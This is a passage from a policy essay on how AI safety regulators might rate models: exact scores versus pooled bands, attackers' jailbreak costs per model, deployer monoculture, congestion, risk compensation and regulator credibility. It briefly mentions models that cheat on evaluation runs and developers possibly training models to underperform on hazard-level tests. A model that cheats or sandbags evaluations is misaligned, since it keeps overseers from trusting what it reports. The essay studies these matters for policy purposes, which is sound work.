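| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Suppose the bottom band holds five models and an attacker could break any of them for $300. He would succeed with the first one he tried. If only one of the five were that weak, he could give up on each stronger model after spending $300, so finding the weak one would cost him $900 on average and $1,500 at most. An exact ranking would save him an average of $600, which is unlikely to matter to someone planning a serious attack.

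These costs are approximate. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort and says an expert could probably find many more ways in. Someone without FAR.AI's tools might pay more. Developers have since released newer versions of all four models. But the costs would have to be many times higher before a band of five became a real obstacle.

A "below standard" label can also help attackers. With a cutoff of $1,000, the bottom band would contain Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, so the label would show attackers which two models are cheap to break. The regulator could hide them only by putting them in the same band as the two strong models. A public library that offers a model to anonymous visitors then couldn't use the ratings to avoid the weak ones, while an attacker could still try all four for $1,200.

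And attackers don't have to rely on the regulator, since Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis already publish misuse results for individual models.

### When hiding the weakest model would work

Pooling would deter more attackers if even the weakest model were expensive to break. If breaking it cost $14,000 and an attacker had to spend that much on each model he tried, a band of five would raise his average cost from $14,000 to $42,000, which might stop some people. Pooling therefore works best when the regulator has the least to hide, because every model in the band already has fairly good safeguards.

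The risk of getting caught could matter more than money. Suppose that each time an attacker tries a model, there is a 20% chance that its developer detects him and ends the attack. With a ranking, he goes straight to the weakest model and succeeds 80% of the time. If he has to search a band of five for it in random order, he succeeds only about 54% of the time. This protection requires that detection by one developer stop him from using the other models, so developers would have to share information or involve the police. It wouldn't work for open-weight models, because an attacker can run those on his own computer, where no developer can watch.

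The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, has already withheld this kind of detail. GAO tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The summary of its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names all four but labels their results "Platform A" to "Platform D". Customers therefore can't use the results to choose between the platforms, and no developer has to answer publicly for a particular result.

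### Publicity can get safeguards fixed

FAR.AI argues for publishing, saying that every weakness it found is of a known type that other developers already defend against in their own products. If so, a developer at the bottom of a public ranking and its customers both know that the developer can improve.

In an invented example, criminals successfully misuse a weak model ten times a week while a band hides its weakness, and 15 times a week once a ranking exposes it. If the developer takes a year to fix the model without publicity and eight weeks with it, there are 520 cases of misuse before the fix under the band and 120 under the ranking. The ranking leads to less misuse as long as publicity gets the model fixed within about 35 weeks.

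This leaves out that attackers can switch models. If xAI alone had fixed Grok 4.5, an attacker could still have broken Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. If Google had also fixed its model, the cheapest of the four to break would have cost over $14,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes when the last developer with a weak model fixes it, and publicity that reaches only the worst developer achieves little.

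A minimum standard puts pressure on all developers at once. FAR.AI published one alongside its leaderboard. It is built from defences developers already use, and FAR.AI suggests governments could require it in public purchasing. Developers might stop just above the cutoff, as happens with other ratings, but that matters less for misuse because much of the harm depends on the weakest model attackers can reach.

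It is uncertain how quickly developers would respond to such rankings. Medicare insurers improved within a year of a rating change, but they risked losing customers, whereas few customers may choose an AI model for how well it resists requests for help with weapons. Developers of open-weight models also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

The regulator can avoid much of the conflict through timing. It could tell the developer the exact result first, publish only the band for a fixed period such as 90 days, and then publish the exact result whether or not the developer has fixed the model. This would give developers a deadline and attackers less time to use the information. The delay would provide very little protection for an open-weight model that nobody can fix.

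### When too many deployers pick the same model

A ranking can also cause harm that nobody intends. If every deployer picks the model ranked safest, one fault in it can affect them all at once. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalizing this problem. They showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because everyone makes the same mistakes.

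Suppose 100 hospitals choose between two models that help schedule emergency care. Model A breaks down in 1% of weeks and model B in 1.2%. When a few hospitals have trouble, others can take their patients, but when many do, the patients have nowhere to go. To reflect this, let the harm equal the square of the number of hospitals affected at once.

If the regulator ranks the models, all the hospitals choose A, and the expected harm per week is 0.01 × 100² = 100. If it puts both models in one band and the hospitals split evenly between them, the expected harm is 0.01 × 50² + 0.012 × 50² = 55, provided the models never break down in the same week. The band nearly halves the expected harm even though the hospitals' models are slightly worse on average. If harm rose only in proportion to the number of hospitals affected, ranking would be better.

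The result depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the hospitals split between the two models. If both models have the same rating, the hospitals may all buy the cheaper one. If that is B, the expected harm rises to 120, which is worse than under the ranking. A pooled band spreads demand only when price, capability and habit don't lead all buyers to the same model.

The other is that the models fail at different times. If both fail together in a share c of weeks, the expected harm with an even split is 55 + 5,000c. This is 80 when c is 0.5% and 100 when c is 0.9%, at which point the band no longer has an advantage.

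A regulator could address the problem more directly by requiring hospitals to keep a second model ready, or by publishing how many critical services depend on each model. It could do either while still publishing exact ratings.

### When users notice the crowd

The hospitals ignore the harm they cause together. But users sometimes feel the crowding directly, for instance when a popular model slows down or its developer limits how much each customer can use, which gives them their own reason to switch to another model. Game theorists call this a congestion game and usually study it using the example of drivers choosing between roads.

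*Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) shows that well-chosen information about uncertain road conditions can reduce congestion and make people better off overall. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of Google easing congestion by telling drivers only roughly how bad the traffic is.

Whether such vagueness helps depends on how crowding builds up. Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games* that full disclosure is optimal if delays rise in a straight line with traffic, all drivers have the same options, only the fixed part of the delay is uncertain and the road network is simple enough. A set of parallel roads is simple enough, and so would be a plain choice between models. But full disclosure can be suboptimal if delays rise at an increasing rate as traffic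 grows.

One of their examples translates easily to AI models. There are two models, and using the less safe one adds 1 to a user's loss. Without a rating, users can't tell which is safer. Each user also bears a loss from crowding, equal to either the share of users on the same model or the square of that share. The last row of the table adds a third option, in which the regulator privately recommends one model to each user.

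| What the regulator does | Average cost if crowding equals the share | Average cost if crowding equals the share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the models | 1 | 1 |
| Pools them in one band | 1 | 0.75 |
| Recommends one privately to each user | 0.875 | 0.67 |

With a ranking, everyone uses the safer model and loses 1 to crowding. With a band, users split evenly between the two models. In the second column, they lose 0.25 to crowding and an average of 0.5 to worse safety, for a total of 0.75. This gain comes entirely from the curved loss from crowding, since in the first column less crowding exactly offsets worse safety.

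Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, find the same tie for two roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. They also find that fully informed drivers react twice as strongly as would be best for everyone, because each driver ignores the delay they cause others. Similarly, in the first column of the table, the best outcome is for three quarters of users to choose the safer model, a shift of 25 percentage points from an even split, but a ranking shifts users by 50 points.

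Private recommendations can correct this overreaction. The regulator would recommend the safer model to three quarters of users in the first case and two thirds in the second. Users would follow the advice because the recommended model is more likely to be the safer one. But a public rating can't divide users this way, and users who compared their private recommendations could work out which model was safer. A company that routes requests for many customers could do this more easily by dividing the traffic itself.

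Prices can also spread demand. *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2022) shows that truthful public information can make congestion worse than no information, but that an operator who also uses monetary incentives can guarantee that it won't. An AI developer that charges more when its servers are busy already gives some users a reason to go elsewhere, although its price may not reflect the harm of many services failing together.

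People also take time to adjust. In *Congestion Information and Efficiency*, a laboratory experiment, giving everyone information was counterproductive in the short run. In the long run, participants changed their behaviour, and informing some or all of them led to better outcomes than informing nobody. New AI models may arrive before users have adjusted to the last ranking.

### Do different models fail together?

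Research on concentration in AI mostly measures how similarly models behave, and less often how many deployers depend on each one. A regulator would need those counts to judge whether a ranking was crowding deployers onto the same few models. Similarity matters too, because spreading users over several models achieves little if the models share the same faults.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), that covered 224 problems, twelve models and five programming languages. Programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if the models' errors were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more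 accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. A band of highly rated models might therefore offer less variety than the number of models in it suggests.

Attackers could also exploit shared weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that different models can have the same vulnerabilities because developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on those models' faults. But not all weaknesses are shared, since two of the models FAR.AI tested withstood the attacks that broke the other two.

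Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much similarity is too much depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and they share five of those errors. If all questions were equally hard, independent models would share only one error on average, so five would be a large excess. But if 20 of the questions are hard, and each model gets half of those wrong and none of the easy ones, independent models would also share five on average, so there would be no excess.

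A regulator doesn't need to settle which comparison is right, because the hospital example depends only on c, the rate at which both models fail together, whether the cause is shared training data or a hard problem. The choice of tasks still matters, since models that fail together on difficult code may fail separately on emergency schedules. An outage at one developer's data centre probably won't affect its rivals, so spreading users across developers protects better against outages than against faults their models share.

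Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think that the dangers of relying on one algorithm are overstated. They consider three objections to doing so in areas such as hiring and lending, and find that some have force but none is decisive in general. For example, they doubt that sharing an algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere they apply. Their argument is a good reason not to treat every popular model as a problem. It applies less to hospitals that all lose the same system in the same week, because the harm comes from losing it at the same time.

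### When a better rating leads to fewer checks

A deployer rarely relies on the model alone. A bank may have staff review some of its assistant's answers, and it may decide that a highly rated model needs less review. The risk to its customers is therefore

total risk = model risk × share of failures the deployer misses

A better model raises total risk if the share of failures that users miss grows by a larger factor than the model's failure rate shrinks. For example, if the failure rate halves but a bank using the model misses three times as large a share of failures, 50% more failures reach its customers.

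This can happen even when a deployer reasons correctly. Suppose each missed failure costs the deployer 1, and catching a share s of failures costs 5s² per 1,000 tasks, so more thorough checks are more expensive. With r failures per 1,000 tasks, the deployer does best by catching a share r/10 of them.

| Model failures per 1,000 tasks | Share missed | Failures that reach customers | Deployer's total cost |
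|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.95 |

A deployer that moves from 8 failures to 5 saves money, but more failures reach its customers. The customers are better off than at the start only once the model's rate falls below 2. If the deployer bore all the harm, this would be a reasonable trade between safety and the cost of checks. It is a problem when customers bear some of the harm and the deployer ignores their share.

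Hiding good results to keep deployers careful can let more failures reach customers. Suppose the regulator puts two equally common models, with 2 and 8 failures per 1,000 tasks, in the same band. A deployer that expects the average of 5 catches half the failures of whichever model it gets, so an average of 2.5 per 1,000 tasks reach its customers. With exact ratings, only 1.6 reach them, whichever model it gets. As with the bank that underspends on safeguards, pooling only misdirects the deployer's effort.

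The answer changes if deployers' checks are all-or-nothing. Suppose they review everything when they expect more than 4 failures, review nothing otherwise, and catch 90% of failures when they review. Two equally common models have 3 and 7 failures. With exact ratings, deployers review only the worse model, and an average of 1.85 failures get through. If one band covers both models, deployers expect 5 failures and review both, so an average of 0.5 get through. If the models instead have 1 and 5 failures, deployers who see a shared band expect 3 and review neither. An average of 3 failures then get through, compared with 0.75 under exact ratings.

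The worst outcome occurs when a deployer misreads the label. In the first example, if a deployer's model has 5 failures and the deployer thinks "approved" means 1, it catches 10% of the failures instead of 50%, and 4.5 reach its customers. The regulator could reduce this risk by stating on the label whether it tested the model alone or with human review, and which checks a deployer should keep.

### What other safety fields have found

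Researchers call this kind of response risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had offset almost all the benefits of car safety rules. Later evidence doesn't support an effect that large. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis*, the effect occurs in many settings but generally offsets less than half of the direct benefit. American road deaths per head fell by more than half between the 1960s and 2012, mostly because of vehicle safety standards.

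That would change the outcome of the move from 8 failures to 5. If the deployer kept catching 80% of failures, the number that reach customers would fall from 1.6 to 1.0. If it offset less than half of that benefit, as drivers generally do, the number would be below 1.3. The full reversal in the table could happen, but experience on the roads suggests it is unusual.

Bicycle helmets are a common test case. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists who wear helmets take more risks. Eighteen found no evidence that they do, three had mixed results, and two supported the idea. Careful people may be more likely to wear a helmet, so studies that only compare wearers with non-wearers could miss some added risk-taking. Even so, the review gives little reason to expect a large effect.

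Overestimating risk compensation can cause harm. Slate's *The Insidious Idea About "Safety" That Keeps Putting Us in Danger* describes how motorcycle associations campaigned against helmet laws as the idea of risk compensation became popular after 1975, and 28 American states repealed theirs. A regulator could make a similar mistake by withholding good ratings because deployers might relax their precautions.

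However, the effect could be larger for deployers than for cyclists. Cyclists who take more risks may get hurt themselves, whereas a company that cuts its review team saves money immediately and may never have to pay for the failures its customers suffer. The company can also plan the cut as part of its budget.

There is little evidence from AI use. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people delegated more decisions once they could see which AI system was good. But they could only answer on their own or delegate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people check a highly rated system's answers less.

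A regulator could test this by giving two groups of staff the same model with different ratings, planting a known number of errors in the model's answers, and counting how many each group catches.

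## Whether a regulator can keep to a banding rule

Users respond to a band as intended only if they believe the regulator followed its announced rule when assigning models to it. But the regulator assigns models after seeing their results, when breaking the rule may look useful and few outsiders know the scores.

### When a regulator wants to break its own rule

A regulator that cares about everyone often has no reason to break its banding rule. Take the market with ten unsafe, ten middling and ten safe models. Adopting an unsafe model is worth −4 to a user and −10 to society, a middling one is worth +1 to a user and −1 to society, and a safe one is worth +2 to both. The regulator rates the unsafe and middling models "below standard", and users adopt only the safe ones. The regulator still prefers this outcome after seeing the results, because moving any model to the other band would make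 society worse off.

The regulator is tempted to break the rule when the band is full. After another authority has banned eight of the unsafe models, the best rule keeps two middling models out of the band, and society's total is 18. If the regulator secretly added those two to the band while users still believed the rule, the total would rise to 20. But if users expected the regulator to do this, the band would no longer deter them, and the total would fall to −10.

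An "approved" band for overcautious users can fail in the same way. With 25 middling models and ten safe ones, the regulator can approve 20 of the middling models along with all the safe ones, for a total of 40. Approving the other five middling models would add 5 if users didn't suspect it. If they did, they would reject every approved model, and the total would be zero. In both markets, users' suspicion causes the loss even when the regulator is honest.

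Someone who wants the same result whatever the tests show is always tempted to misreport them. If the prosecutor in the earlier example could write the forensic report himself, he would call every defendant guilty. The judge would know this and ignore the report, and the conviction rate would fall from 60% to zero.

### A central bank under pressure

Many institutions resist pressure some of the time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) works out how much persuasion is still possible in that case. In its main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible in her country. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm doesn't know which.

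| Firm's choice | Profit in a good economy | Profit in a bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large investment (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small investment (1) | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| No investment (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes the large investment if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, and invests nothing if it is less than 25% sure. Otherwise, it makes the small investment. Without any information, it therefore invests 1 and expects a profit of 0.25.

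The leader commissions a report from the central bank and announces how the bank will prepare it. With some probability, which Lipnowski and colleagues call the bank's credibility, the bank prepares the report as announced. Otherwise, it issues whatever message the leader wants. The firm sees the message but can't tell whether the bank followed the announced method or the leader chose the message.

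If the bank always resists, the leader does best with a vague report, which is favourable in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. The firm then puts the chance of a good economy at 75% after a favourable report and 25% after an unfavourable one. It invests 1.5 on average, but its expected profit is still 0.25.

If the bank gives in to the leader a third of the time, the vague report no longer persuades the firm, because the firm knows that many favourable messages come from her. She has to commission a report that reveals the truth exactly. In 300 cases, the bank would report honestly 200 times, sending 100 favourable and 100 unfavourable messages. In the other 100 cases, the leader would make it send a favourable message, which would be true 50 times. So 150 of the 200 favourable messages would be true, just enough to make the firm 75% sure.

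| Chance that the leader influences the report | Average investment, leader's choice of report | Firm's profit, leader's choice of report | Firm's profit, law requires a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 1.4 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 33.3% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the leader chooses the report, the firm benefits from a moderately weak bank, because the leader must release more bad news to keep the good news believable. If the bank's weakness is above one third, even an exact report can't make the firm confident enough to make the large investment. The leader then does best by revealing nothing, which leaves the firm no better off than it would be without a report.

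The last column applies the same payoffs to a case the paper doesn't cover, in which a law requires the bank to plan an exact report whatever the leader prefers. The information is then worth less the more often the bank gives in. Compared with having no report, the firm gains 0.25 if the bank always resists, about 0.06 if it gives in half the time, and nothing if it always gives in.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, unless the sender would be happy for the audience to know the truth in every case, there is some prior and some level of credibility at which a tiny loss of credibility sharply reduces the sender's payoff. Such drops rarely occur at full credibility, so slight doubts about a very trustworthy regulator needn't do much harm. For a less trustworthy regulator, the example suggests that users should look at how often it publishes bad news. If it has never rated a major domestic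 developer's model "below standard", users have little reason to believe its approvals.

### Pressures on an AI regulator

A government that wants its own country's firms to win is in much the same position as the head of state. Suppose political pressure gives every unsafe or middling model the same chance of a false "approved" label, and users know this chance. In the market with ten models of each type, users keep adopting approved models as long as the chance is below two thirds. A much smaller chance is enough to harm society, whose total falls from 20 to 9 if the chance is 10%. Above about 18%, the public would be better off with no ratings.

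Exact ratings alone don't solve this. If the same pressure produced false scores, society's total would fall from 10 to zero as the chance of this rose from zero to 10%. But outsiders can check a published score against their own tests more easily than they can check a band.

A developer whose model narrowly misses a cutoff has the most to gain from a small concession. Suppose the regulator approves models that cheat in less than 5% of runs. A model that cheated in 7 of 125 runs has a rate of 5.6% and fails. If its developer persuades the regulator that one of those runs wasn't really cheating, the rate drops to 4.8% and the model passes. With exact scores, the same concession would hardly matter. The developer may be right about that run, but developers whose models passed have no reason to look for runs where the regulator missed cheating.

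Developers can also change a model without changing its name. If each month's update has a 5% chance of moving a model into another band, about 14% of models will have moved at least once after three months and 46% after a year. Users would then be relying on labels that may be wrong, even though the regulator has followed its rule. The regulator may also be reluctant to retest a popular model, because thousands of deployers would have to replace it if it failed.

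The regulator can promise to keep scores confidential, but a court or legislature could still force their release, or a disgruntled employee could leak them. A customer who sues a developer, for example, might ask the court to order disclosure. In the market with ten models of each type, publication would cut society's total from 20 to 10. A deployer that expects a leak may also postpone its choice until the scores come out.

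### What could hold a regulator to its rule

Published cutoffs protect developers against unfair rejection, because a developer that knows its own score will complain. They are much less useful against unfair approval, because the developer that benefits will keep quiet and outsiders would need almost 6,000 runs to show that a model with a true rate of 5.6% should have failed a 5% cutoff.

Independent testers can make the measurements instead of the regulator, but it matters who hires them. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July version of a bill in the US Congress that would require each of the largest developers to hire a licensed verification organisation. A developer that can pick its own verifier may look for a lenient one. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would have GAO report every year on whether the auditors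 are still independent of the industry. A regulator could go further and assign testers at random.

There may not be enough testers to assign. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposal for comparable reports and third-party audits relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that didn't exist yet.

Expiry dates on labels deal with model updates and let the regulator revise its cutoffs without breaking a promise. But frequent retesting also causes errors. With a 5% cutoff, a model that cheats in 4.1% of runs over the long term should pass, but it fails a 125-run test about 25% of the time. If the regulator retested it every three months, it would have only about a 31% chance of passing all four tests in a year. The regulator should therefore use longer tests for renewals, or withdraw a label only after a second test confirms the failure.

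Releasing the full scores after a delay is the best protection against cheating by the regulator, because people can eventually check every label. In the earlier market where eight of the unsafe models are gone, an honest regulator produces a total of 18 a year, or 72 over four years. A dishonest one produces 20 a year until the scores come out. If users then stop trusting its bands, it has to publish exact scores, which produce 10 a year.

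| When the scores come out | Four-year total if the regulator cheats |
|---|---|
| After one year | 50 |
| After three years | 70 |
| Never | 80 |

Cheating is worthwhile only if the delay before scores are published is longer than about three years. Publishing a model's score also ends the band's effect if the model is still on the market. This matters little if most users have moved to newer models by then, unless the old scores help them guess how safe the newer models are.

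### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to document their own methods and report on them. None of these laws requires a regulator to publish a safety rating of each model.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrective measures. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories agree to justify the levels of risk they accept, but they set most of the criteria themselves. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code. The framework has a section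 on risk tiers, but a developer uses such tiers to manage its own models, and they may not mean the same thing as another developer's tiers.

A regulator couldn't easily build bands from what developers disclose. Martino Lena cites OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 such tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50% by OpenAI's method and 30% if refusals count as failures. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where developers make such choices, so that outsiders can compare them.

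The three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). California's SB 53 came first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design and disclose their own ways of managing risk while empowering the government to verify their claims. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. California may go further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports new proposals there for emergency shutdowns and for independent monitors in AI companies. Monitors could supply the measurements for a rating, but someone would still have to publish the rating.

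### A federal framework without a public rule

In August, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do but wasn't releasing it publicly. Only the government and those it has briefed can therefore check whether the framework requires any ratings. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking and gives some organisations "trusted partner" status. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that this status has no established criteria.

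Bayesian persuasion doesn't work if the rule is secret. In the first clinic example, an approval would reassure the clinic completely if only the best six models passed, but would give it no information if all ten did. Two clinics that guessed different rules would draw different conclusions from the same label, and neither could tell if the government later changed the rule.

Secret test questions don't cause this problem, because a regulator can classify every question in a test of cyberattack skills and still publish what the test measures and where the cutoff lies. The federal framework may also have other purposes, such as warning officials about a dangerous model before its release, and secrecy interferes with those much less.

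Congress is considering three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and hold models to government standards, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

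The comparison mentions no public rating in any of the three. Approval before release would work like one very wide band, because users would know that every new model had passed but not how the models differed. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, but hiring auditors doesn't by itself give the public a rating.

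### Hazard levels and voluntary ratings

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, comes closer to a public scale. Federal agencies and national laboratories would agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, following the example of the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners with full access would work inside the companies and check whether each model's safeguards match its level.

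A hazard level is a legal class rather than a safety rating, since each level brings duties. A user who took a high level as a warning might avoid a model with excellent safeguards. The proposal doesn't say whether the agencies would publish every model's level.

A public scale would give outsiders a standard to hold the agencies to, and examiners inside a company could learn about updates as developers make them. These measures would address two of the pressures on a regulator. But developers would then want their models to fall just below a cutoff, because a lower level would mean fewer duties. Some might train a model to do badly on the tests that set its level.

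Proposals for voluntary ratings go back further. NTIA, a US government agency, suggested in *Market Development* (2024) that a market for trustworthy AI could grow if public or private bodies were able to grade or certify systems. Kevin Frazier develops the idea in ProMarket, using the American film industry's ratings as a model. Developers could submit their systems to a third party, which would test them against public criteria and certify them for particular uses, such as "child-safe" or "financial-advisory". Frazier argues that one national scheme would spare small companies the cost of conflicting state rules.

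He anticipates the objection that an industry scheme could turn into "certification theater", and proposes a governing council of developers, regulators, consumer advocates and academics who serve staggered terms. He cites the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and requires its industry, environmental and community members to agree. State attorneys general would pursue companies that misrepresent their ratings, and could also watch the rating body. Watching the rating body matters most for commitment, because punishing companies for false claims doesn't stop a rater from approving too many companies. A rater in a voluntary scheme also has a reason to be lenient, since developers that dislike its standards can leave.

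### What silence means when ratings are voluntary

In theory, voluntary ratings can reveal almost as much as mandatory ones. Suppose ten models have scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and buyers pay for the score they expect. With no ratings, they expect 55, so the five developers whose models score higher get them rated. Buyers then expect an average of 30 from the rest, so the developers of the models scoring 40 and 50 get them rated too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst model is unrated. If a rating costs a developer as much as buyers pay for 12 points, unravelling stops with the three worst models unrated.

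A missing rating is harder to interpret when developers of safe models also have reasons to decline one. Suppose a fifth of models are unsafe and their developers always decline a rating. If no other developers decline, an unrated model is certainly unsafe. If a quarter of the other developers decline for commercial reasons, the chance that an unrated model is unsafe falls to one half.

Martino Lena notes that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, yet committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. Good faith, commercial judgment or outside pressure could explain either decision, so the refusal is hard to interpret. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

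Under a voluntary pass-or-fail scheme, no developer would apply for a "below standard" label, so users would treat the lack of a label as a fail. In the market with ten models of each type, society still gets 20 if the developers of all ten safe models apply. If four of them don't apply, users decline those four models along with the unsafe and middling ones, and the total falls to 12. A mandatory scheme would avoid this loss.

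If developers could get exact scores on request, those with middling models would ask for them, which would undo the pooling entirely and lower society's total to 10. A regulator that wants to pool must therefore refuse to certify exact scores even when developers ask for them, but it can't stop developers from going to another tester.

A mandatory scheme is most useful before a model's release. Once a model is on the market, Gray Swan and others can test it without the developer's cooperation. But developers can withhold unreleased models, versions without safeguards and records of what went wrong during training. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained in a letter to the US Senate that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.
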